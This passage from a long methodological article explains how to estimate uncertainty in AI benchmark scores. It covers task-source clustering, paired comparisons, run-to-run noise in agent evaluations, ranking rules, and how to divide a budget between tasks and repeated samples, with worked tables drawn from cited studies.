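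In their simulations with clustered data, only this method had close to the intended coverage at every size. Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage on small benchmarks. As in the test of the uniform prior, the simulated data matched the Bayesian model's assumptions, but the method still did well when the researchers changed the distribution of μ. A real benchmark might mix trivial and impossible tasks in a way that no beta distribution matches, so the method's intervals are a large improvement on the normal ones but may not always have the intended coverage.

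NIST offers a different model, the *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each question's difficulty as well as the language models' abilities. In NIST's tests with 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for the population average than the per-task formula, but it requires more assumptions.

### Kinds of task as a third level

A benchmark with many samples can still give an imprecise estimate for a kind of task if the samples come from only a few tasks. Suppose success probabilities vary uniformly from 0 to 1 across mazes. Twelve videos of one randomly chosen maze then estimate the average for mazes in general with a standard error of 0.31, compared with 0.14 for one video of each of twelve randomly chosen mazes. An evaluator with one maze also can't calculate the error from the results, because the formula for the population error divides by M − 1, which is zero.

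For claims about tasks in general, kinds of task form a third level above tasks and samples. Suppose a benchmark has J kinds of task, with M tasks in total divided equally among them. Let u be the variance of the average success probability from kind to kind, and w the variance among tasks of the same kind. If the kinds are random draws as well, the variance of the score is

u/J + w/M + q/(Mn).

More mazes reduce w/M, but only more kinds of task reduce u/J.

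Milletarì and Kundu's agent data show how much this can matter. They tested a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, in five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. Its average success rate ranged from 46% in consulting services to 64% in retail, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. The overall average is 52%. For tasks of these five kinds, its standard error is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points. For business scenarios in general, the standard error is 3.3 points, calculated from the spread of the five averages. Because an estimate from only five scenarios is uncertain, the t distribution replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78, and the 95% margin is about 9 points. This margin assumes that the five scenarios are a random sample.

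Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Each template serves as a kind of task here, and each variant is a task. Qiu had a small language model attempt every problem repeatedly, then drew 1,000 versions of a 100-problem benchmark in each of four ways, with 16 attempts per problem:

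| Templates × variants | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the real spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates helped, but ten templates were too few for it to work fully. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. A bootstrap over repositories had 53% coverage with 40 tasks from two repositories, and 0% with one repository.

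Qiu proposes estimating the correlation within a source from other data, such as a pilot or the published results of earlier systems, and using it to widen the interval. If the correlation is ρ and each source supplies m tasks, the interval should be √[1 + (m − 1)ρ] times as wide. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so with ten variants per template, the interval should be 2.8 times as wide. On the concentrated benchmarks, this adjustment brought coverage for the average success rate to between 93% and 98%, but coverage for pass@16 fell as low as 76%.

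The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, repositories typically accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results, but 40 tasks from two repositories gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 random tasks would. The correlation also depends on the model, so a value estimated from one system may not apply to another.

Most of the 62 tasks in the Veo 3 survey are the only one of their kind, unlike those in a benchmark with ten variants per template. If the survey's tasks were a random selection, their average would be good evidence about a broad range of visual tasks. The survey would still provide very little evidence about any single kind, and it can't be used to separate u from w.

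### Hand-picked tasks

The term v/M depends on the tasks being random draws from a population. This holds for the quantitative maze tests of Wiedemer and colleagues, who generated the 50 mazes of each size at random, so the population is the set of mazes their generator can produce. But people write or choose most benchmark tasks, and nobody can list the population those tasks came from. Miller describes it as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Milletarì and Kundu call random drawing "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee of benchmark construction".

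The assumption is easiest to defend when a team writes tasks to a fixed brief, without looking at how models perform on them. The same team could have written a different set, and v/M estimates how much the score would vary between such sets. Leaving out v/M means claiming that the score doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, which is almost never true.

However, the population is then the tasks this team would write, and users may bring different ones. The assumption fails more seriously when the results influence the selection. A team might drop tasks that current models already solve, which lowers the average, or set failures aside, as the Veo 3 survey does when it lists them without rates. The standard error does not account for the resulting bias. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiments, choosing repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, gave an average score 3 to 4 points below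 the score on all 500 tasks. Qiu could measure that bias only because the full set was available. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of it.

Deliberate selection can also make the score more stable than the formula v/M predicts. When Qiu drew five tasks from each of eight of the ten repositories that were large enough, the scores varied 4% less than with 40 tasks drawn at random. A team that balances its tasks across subjects may also reduce its error this way.

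If the evaluator can't defend the assumption that the tasks were drawn at random, the fixed-task average and its error q/(Mn) are still valid, because they require only independent samples and correct grades. Publishing the rate for each task also lets readers apply their own weights. In Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example, a company that knows its requests divide 75 to 25 can combine the two rates into 0.35 rather than use the benchmark's 0.5. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the standard error of this average is √[Σ wᵢ² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(n − 1)]. The population error is still worth reporting as a rough guide to how much the score depends on the choice of tasks, provided the evaluator states that it assumes the tasks were drawn at random.

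For the 62 Veo 3 tasks with twelve videos each, the fixed-task standard error of the average can't exceed 0.018, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. This standard error applies only to those 62 starting images with those instructions. Extending it to other visual tasks would require an argument about how the researchers chose the original 62.

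## Comparing two models

The simplest way to compare two models is to subtract one average score from the other and combine their standard errors:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

This method works even if the two models attempted different random selections of tasks. If they attempted the same tasks, it usually overstates the error in the difference between their scores. This is because much of the error in each score comes from which tasks were selected, and a hard selection tends to lower both scores together.

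### Subtracting task by task

A *paired comparison* removes this shared part. For each task, the evaluator subtracts model A's observed rate from model B's to get a difference dᵢ. The average of these differences, d̄, equals the gap between the two scores. Miller computes its standard error in the same way as for a single score:

paired standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/(M − 1)] / √M.

Suppose two models attempt ten tasks, with 20 samples per task:

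| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, model A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Successes, model B | 2 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Difference | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Model A averages 0.47 and model B 0.61, so B leads by 0.14. Each score has a standard error of about 0.097, mainly because the tasks range from very hard to very easy. The unpaired standard error of the lead is 0.137, which gives a 95% interval of −0.15 to 0.43, so the unpaired test doesn't detect a difference. The paired standard error is 0.045, which gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.24 and excludes zero. Because there are ten tasks, both intervals use the t distribution, with multipliers of 2.10 (unpaired) and 2.26 (paired). An unpaired comparison would need about nine times as many tasks to be as precise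 as the paired one.

Pairing lowers the variance of the gap by 2·Cov(p_A, p_B)/M, where the covariance measures how much the two models' rates rise and fall together across tasks. If the two sets of rates have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − ρ. For a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half. When several tasks share a source, the evaluator should sum the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each group before squaring, as with a single score.

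Pairing requires the results for each task, or at least the correlation between the models' results, but many leaderboards publish only averages. Wang compared many pairs of language models and offers a rule of thumb: with one sample per task, the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, that is 4 points, so a gap must reach about 8 points to be significant, compared with 11 points without pairing. Pairing and also averaging many samples per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

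Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired analysis gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5.

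### Better on these tasks, or on new ones

A gap between two models has the same two possible targets as a single score. Write v_d for the variance across tasks of the true difference p_B − p_A, and q_A and q_B for the two within-task variances. Then

variance for the fixed tasks = (q_A + q_B)/(Mn),

variance for new tasks = v_d/M + (q_A + q_B)/(Mn).

The paired standard error estimates the uncertainty when the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set. In the ten-task example, it is 0.045. The standard error for the fixed tasks is only slightly lower, at 0.041, because most of the variation in the differences is sampling noise. Pairing can't reduce the fixed-task error, since the difficulty of a fixed set of tasks doesn't contribute to it.

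Which model is better can depend on which of the two targets we use. Wang's model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Suppose a rival gets 52 right, also the same ones every time. The rival is certainly better on those 100 questions. But if the questions one model gets right are unrelated to those the other gets right, the models give different answers on about 50 of them, and the standard error of the two-point lead for new questions is about 7 points.

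### Ten runs of the same agent

Most published scores for agents come from one run of the benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such a score depends on luck. They tested three language models on SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for programming) and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps: their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. They tested each combination at a recommended temperature and at zero, and ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

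| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Devstral-2 scored between 60.6% and 66.6% at temperature zero in nano-agent. The range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation, typically 1.5 points, is more useful.

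Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of 2 to 3 points may be noise. If an agent's runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · 1.5, or 2.1 points. An evaluator who compared this agent with itself would see a gap of at least 2 points about 35% of the time and at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A gap between two single runs must reach 4.2 points to be significant at the 5% level, but averaging about nine runs per agent makes the test likely to detect a true gain of 2 points. These figures cover only noise on the 500 fixed tasks, so a claim about new programming tasks must also account for v_d/M.

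In nano-agent, two DeepSWE-preview attempts at the same task typically diverged early, at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of Qwen3-32B attempts at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one attempt continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

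Bjarnason and colleagues also say that the variation was never lower at temperature zero and was sometimes higher. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs are too few to establish such a rise, because they determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Calculating the noise from the results on each task is much more precise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, estimating the variance from the spread of the five totals was about 500 times as noisy as estimating it question by question.

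Some gaps in the table are far too large to be noise between runs. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview beat the model it was fine-tuned from by 15 points in nano-agent and by 10.5 in R2E-Gym. At temperature zero in R2E-Gym, it trailed that model by 3.1 points. With ten runs each, the standard error of that gap is about 0.7 points, so the reversal on these tasks is real. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview were nearly tied in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks in nano-agent.

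### Ranking eleven models

Ranking many models is harder than comparing two, because some of them will probably be close. Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k in rankings with a Bayesian estimate. They start with a uniform prior for each question, so c successes in n samples give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), and they average these estimates over the questions. The result is

(n·r̄ + 1)/(n + 2),

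where r̄ is the plain average success rate. This always rises with r̄, so models with the same number of samples come out in the same order by either method. What the Bayesian method adds is a measure of uncertainty that doesn't shrink to zero after a perfect score. If p̃ᵢ is the estimate for question i, the standard deviation of the overall estimate is

√[Σ p̃ᵢ(1 − p̃ᵢ)/(n + 3)] / M.

The method also works for answers graded with partial credit. However, it pulls scores towards one half when n is small. For example, a model that fails all three samples on every question gets an estimate of 20%.

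Hariri and colleagues tested the method on eleven language models, using questions from four mathematics competitions and 80 samples per question. They used the models' average success over all 80 samples as the reference ranking, then checked how many samples per question each measure needed before its ranking matched the reference and stopped changing. They repeated the calculation on 100,000 resampled versions of the data.

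| Competition | Plain average or Bayesian estimate | Best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 samples | 48.5 samples |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 samples | 69.5 samples |
| AIME 2024 | settled within 80 | often did not settle |
| AIME 2025 | conflicting accounts | often did not settle |

For AIME 2025, the paper's opening summary says that the Bayesian ranking settles, but its results section says that the ranking did not settle within 80 samples.

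This test favours the average, because the reference is also a ranking by average. Pass@8 can rank models differently even with unlimited samples if their successes are spread differently across questions. The results are good evidence against using pass@k as a shortcut to a ranking by average success, but they don't show that pass@k is a poor measure for someone who can retry. The test also requires all eleven models to be in exactly the right order, so one pair with close scores can add dozens to the number of samples needed. With only ten samples per question, the ranking by average already had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the reference, so fewer than about one in twenty pairs were out of order.

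### When intervals overlap

Hariri and colleagues advise evaluators not to "declare a winner when intervals overlap". This rule is stricter than testing the difference between the scores. Suppose two models have independent scores, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 · 1.96 · 2, or 7.8 points. The standard error of the gap is √2 · 2, or 2.8 points, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 · 2.8, or 5.5 points. A gap of 6 points would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap.

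If the two models were equally good, their 95% intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to a test at the 5% level. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common misreading the belief that overlapping intervals imply no significant difference. The advice of Hariri and colleagues is defensible as a cautious rule for announcing winners, but an overlap is not evidence that two models are equal.

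The paper's own rankings use a looser rule, which separates neighbouring models when the z-score of their difference reaches 1.645. In the example above, a gap of 4.7 points is enough. Even with this rule, 20 models with 80 samples per question fell into only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and 14 on HMMT 2025.

The overlap rule's strictness has some value when there are many comparisons. Eleven models form 55 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a 5% test on each pair would produce almost three false winners on average, while the overlap rule would produce about 0.3. A more direct approach is to test first whether any of the models differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to Miller's paired test when there are only two models.

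The intervals of Hariri and colleagues also apply only to the fixed questions. Their width shrinks towards zero as n grows, so with enough samples almost any two models can be ranked. In one of their simulations, 285 samples per question were enough to separate two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, at a z-score of 1.96. A gap that small on 30 questions could easily reverse on another 30. Intervals for new questions would be wider, and the overlap rule would then be far too strict, because it ignores the correlation between models. In the ten-task example, the separate intervals for new tasks, 0.25 to 0.69 and 0.39 to 0.83, overlap heavily, yet the paired test finds a difference.

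### When the metric decides the winner

Milletarì and Kundu also tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen-3.8-27b on the tasks they had used for the base model, the 507 tasks in five business scenarios that make up the ThinkingBox benchmark. Each version attempted every task 20 times. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had fine-tuned the base model in *One Success Isn't Reliability* using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Fine-tuning raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. All figures in the table are in percentage points. The last column combines the errors of the two scores without pairing.

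| Scenario | Base | Fine-tuned | Gap | Published error of gap | Unpaired error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4 | 62.7 | 9.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Auto insurance | 47.9 | 56.5 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Consulting services | 45.7 | 54.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Retail | 64.0 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Banking support | 47.9 | 62.4 | 14.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

In all five scenarios, the published errors of the gaps match the formula for fixed tasks, (q_A + q_B)/(Mn), while the published errors of the scores allow for new tasks. The retail gain is therefore clear on the 98 retail tasks in the benchmark but uncertain for other retail tasks. A paired error for new tasks would lie between the last two columns. Over all 507 tasks, the gain is clear both for the benchmark's own tasks and for new tasks from the same five scenarios, where even the unpaired error of 2.3 points gives a 95% interval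 of about 5 to 14 points.

The fine-tuned model's advantage was no longer detectable at pass@5 or pass@20, where Milletarì and Kundu's 95% intervals for the difference on new tasks include zero. At pass@20 the two models scored almost the same. The fine-tuned model is the better choice for someone who can run the agent only once, but someone who can make 20 attempts and recognise a good one has little reason to prefer either model.

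Milletarì and Kundu conclude that fine-tuning mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, and the arithmetic supports this. Raising a task's p from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 30 points to its pass@1 but almost nothing to its pass@20, which was already above 99.9%, whereas raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 10 points to pass@1 and 88 to pass@20. A 9-point gain at pass@1 with hardly any at pass@20 must therefore come mostly from tasks that the base model sometimes solved. The fine-tuned model's estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were also higher, as expected if it had become more consistent.

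The pattern doesn't always hold when comparing models at several values of k. Using the R2E-Gym scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 scored 34.4% at pass@1, and Devstral-2 at temperature zero scored 35.4%. At pass@5 they scored 52.9% and 60.3%, so the gap grew from 1 point to about 7.

Still, the models may differ at pass@20 even though no difference was detected. The base model solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, so fine-tuning could add at most about 11 points. With 507 tasks, an unpaired comparison near that level has a 95% margin of about 4 points, so it could miss an improvement that covered a quarter of the remaining tasks.

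Models with similar totals can also solve different tasks. The base model failed all 20 attempts on 54 tasks, and both models failed every attempt on 35, so the fine-tuned model solved 19 tasks that the base model never did. Since the totals are almost equal, the fine-tuned model must also have failed every attempt on a similar number of tasks that the base model solved at least once. Some of these changes are luck, because a task with p = 0.05 produces no success in 20 attempts 36% of the time. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90, so the fine-tuned model was more consistent on average but not on every task.

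The choice of training tasks also limits what the result shows about reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained on 187 tasks that were not in the benchmark. They estimated how often the base model solved each candidate task and left out those with a success rate below 8% or above 90%. The model therefore had little chance to learn from tasks it almost never solved, and including them in training might have raised pass@20 as well.

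## Choosing how many tasks and how many samples

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between adding tasks and drawing more samples per task, and the best choice depends on what the score is for. Estimating the average over a population of tasks mainly requires many tasks, because extra samples can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. The precision of an average over a fixed set of tasks depends on the total number of samples. Judging each task separately requires enough samples on that task, such as 59 with no failures to support a claim of 95% reliability.

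Direct estimates of pass@k and pass^k need at least k samples on every task, but taking more than k isn't always worthwhile. Suppose tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an evaluator with 160 samples wants to estimate the average pass^4 across the population of tasks. Forty tasks with four samples each give a standard error of 0.063, while twenty tasks with eight samples each give 0.072.

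### The limit on what repeated sampling can do

With evenly spread success probabilities, v = 1/12 and q = 1/6. Miller divides the population variance for n samples per task by the variance for one sample and gets

(1 + 2/n)/3.

Compared with one sample per task, two samples cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

The limit can be much lower on a real benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. For the median model, q was about a third of v, compared with twice v in Miller's example.

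| Samples per task | Variance, Miller's example | Variance, median model on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. The reduction is small because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, leaving little noise to average away. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 for most models and warn that the limit could differ at a higher temperature or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

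### One sample per task when new tasks are free

If new tasks cost nothing and the evaluator can afford N samples in total, then M = N/n, and the population variance v/M + q/(Mn) becomes

(vn + q)/N.

For a fixed total number of samples, the standard error rises with the number of samples per task, so the best design uses one sample per task. With 240 samples and Miller's values, the standard error is 0.032 for 240 tasks with one sample each, 0.046 for 60 tasks with four each, and 0.070 for 20 tasks with twelve each.

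### The best number when tasks cost money

New tasks are rarely free, since someone has to write them, check them and build a grader. Let a be the cost of a new task and b the cost of a sample, including grading. A budget B then pays for M = B/(a + bn) tasks, and the population variance is

(v + q/n)(a + bn)/B = (va + qb + vbn + qa/n)/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when vb = qa/n², which gives

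n = √[(q/v) · (a/b)].

With q = 1/6, v = 1/12 and a task that costs as much as eight samples, n = √(2 · 8) = 4. Here is what a budget worth 720 samples would buy:

| Samples per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.046 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.056 |

Choosing half or twice the best number raises the standard error by only 5%, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough.

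Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula. With their pooled estimate of 0.28 for q/v, five runs per problem would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. They say repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, which is where the formula gives n = 1. But n has to be a whole number, and two runs per problem beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

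### Three attempts at 56 physics tasks

In the physics benchmark by You and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts. It passed all three attempts on 8 of the 56 tasks and at least one on 25, so it must have passed exactly one on 12 tasks and exactly two on 5. These counts give estimates of about 0.10 for both q and v, though three attempts per task make them rough. Other designs would have had these standard errors for new tasks:

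| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 56 tasks, 1 attempt | 6.0 points |
| 56 tasks, 3 attempts (the actual design) | 4.9 points |
| 56 tasks, 12 attempts | 4.4 points |
| 168 tasks, 1 attempt | 3.5 points |

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $27 on average, so running twelve attempts per task instead of three would have cost about $13,600 more for this model and reduced the error by half a point. Tripling the number of tasks would have reduced it more, but good tasks were scarce. Each had to come from a physicist's own research project of at least two weeks, and only 56 of 182 submissions made it into the benchmark.

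Running all 26 model configurations once on a task costs about $290, not counting grading. If q = v, the formula for n gives three attempts as the best choice when a new task costs nine times that, or about $2,600. For GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, q is only about 0.36 times v, so a new task would have to cost about $7,400. A task made by a specialist and reviewed in two stages could plausibly cost that much, so three attempts seem sensible.

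Some other benchmarks use far more samples per task. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program inside a game engine, has 84 tasks with 16 attempts each. The next table uses Miller's values of q and v for every design so that the designs can be compared. Errors are in points, and the last column shows what the error would be if each sample were on a different task.

| Design | Tasks × samples | Fixed tasks | New tasks | New tasks, one sample each |
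|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics | 56 × 3 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Veo 3 survey | 62 × 12 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| *OpenGameEval* | 84 × 16 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ThinkingBox | 507 × 20 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

*OpenGameEval* uses eight times as many attempts per model as FrontierPhysics, but its error in estimating performance on new tasks is only a third lower. The extra attempts are more useful for estimating scores on the fixed tasks, and they allow direct estimates of pass^k up to k = 16.

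### How many tasks it takes to detect a difference

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Before comparing two models, an evaluator can calculate how many tasks are needed for a chosen power. For a paired test at the 5% level with 80% power, Miller's formula is

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [v_d + (q_A + q_B)/n]/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and v_d is the variance across tasks of the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

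Suppose the difference is 3 points, each model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Then q_A = q_B = 1/6 and v_d = 1/12.

| Samples per task | Tasks needed | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 | 3,634 |
| 2 | 2,181 | 4,362 |
| 4 | 1,454 | 5,816 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 10,180 |
| Unlimited | 727 | – |

Miller's own example, which has no sampling noise, requires 969 tasks instead of 727 because it uses 1/9 for v_d. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, but with one sampled answer per question, even 1,000 would be far too few to detect a 3-point difference in this example.

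When the number of tasks is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power, in points:

| Tasks | 1 sample | 4 samples | 12 samples | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.6 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| 200 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

If the claim is only about the fixed tasks, v_d drops out, and about 2,900 samples per model are enough to detect a 3-point gain, however many tasks the samples cover. Bjarnason and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes two runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. By their formula, a 3-point gain takes four runs. But if v_d were 1/12, no number of runs on those 500 tasks could reliably detect a gain of less than 3.6 points on new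 tasks.

Small paired tests can have very little power. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) examines methods for making agents more reliable, using 60 tasks per benchmark and one pass-or-fail result per task for each version of the agent. Only tasks where the two versions get different results affect the test. If all of these favour the new version, significance at the 5% level requires six of them (p = 0.031), a gain of 10 percentage points, since five give p = 0.063. A method that fixed 5% of tasks and harmed none would pass this test only 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would require 157 tasks.

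With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, *OpenGameEval* could detect a difference of 9.2 points for the median pair of its 13 models. An unpaired comparison would have needed a difference of 18.3 points.

A power calculation can also overstate power by treating repeated runs of the same task as independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used a pilot to calculate how many pairs of results it needed, then obtained them by running each of 36 tasks 13 times. Results on the same task were correlated, which multiplied the variance by 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome measured. The 468 pairs were therefore worth 38 to 195 independent ones, and the paper acknowledges that the planned power doesn't apply to its tests.

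### Planning from earlier results

All of these formulas require variance estimates before the evaluation begins. A pilot with two or three samples per task can provide rough estimates. Zhou and colleagues recommend spending the rest of the budget on new problems if the pilot shows that further repetition would achieve little. Published results for earlier models may make a pilot unnecessary.

In November 2026, Qiu tested how well such data predict the precision of a later evaluation when tasks share sources. For GSM-Symbolic, the school mathematics problems built from templates, Qiu used a pilot on 15 of the original questions to predict that scores would be 3.49 times as variable with 10 templates as with 100. The ratio measured on other questions was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. With six pilot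 questions, some were off by more than 30%.

On SWE-bench Verified, public results from ten earlier systems predicted the median ratio for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems predicted it almost as well. These predictions are for a typical system, and the true ratio varied considerably between systems.

The predictions had to include the finite population correction because there are so few sources to draw from. Leaving it out caused errors of 25% to 35% on SWE-bench.

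Qiu gives the example of a team that wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The pilot predicts 3.9 points for 50 templates with two variants each and 6.4 for 20 templates with five, so the team needs more than 20 templates. Increasing the variants per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation itself, so it is worth running only if the team reuses its results.

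The formula for the best number of samples per task also works one level up. If u is the variance between sources and w the variance among tasks from the same source, the best number of tasks per source is

√[(w/u) · (cost of a new source/cost of a new task)].

Suppose a new source (a template or repository) costs ten times as much as a new task. On GSM-Symbolic, templates account for about 74% of the variance, so it is best to use about two variants per template. On SWE-bench Verified, repositories account for about 3%, so the best number is about 17 tasks per repository.

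### Repeating only some of the tasks

An evaluator can also repeat only some of the tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each. They want to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs, but the budget covers only 1,100, so they run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the second results nearly always match the first, the remaining runs probably would too, which justifies a narrower confidence interval. Running each task only once might give an equally accurate estimate, but there would be no repeated results to show that it was accurate.

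On recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave intervals that were narrower on average than those from 1,100 of the 4,400 runs drawn at random, for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 31%. The intervals apply only to the fixed tasks.

Another approach is to draw more samples on the tasks whose results vary most. For a fixed set of tasks, the variance of the estimated average is smallest when the number of samples on each task is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of success on that task. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes applying it in two rounds, the first on every question to estimate the variation and the second to divide the remaining samples accordingly. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, estimated each task's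 variance from 16 responses by each of four models. Dividing the samples unevenly gave steadier overall scores than dividing them equally, for every total number of samples it tried.

How much Neyman allocation can reduce the fixed-task variance depends on the benchmark. If success probabilities p range evenly from 0 to 1, perfect allocation reduces it by only 7%. If 80% of tasks always have the same result and the rest have p = 0.5, the reduction is 80%. Evaluators can't fully achieve either reduction because they don't know p in advance. For example, a model will succeed on all of its first three samples 73% of the time on a task with p = 0.9, and the task will then look as if it needs no more samples.

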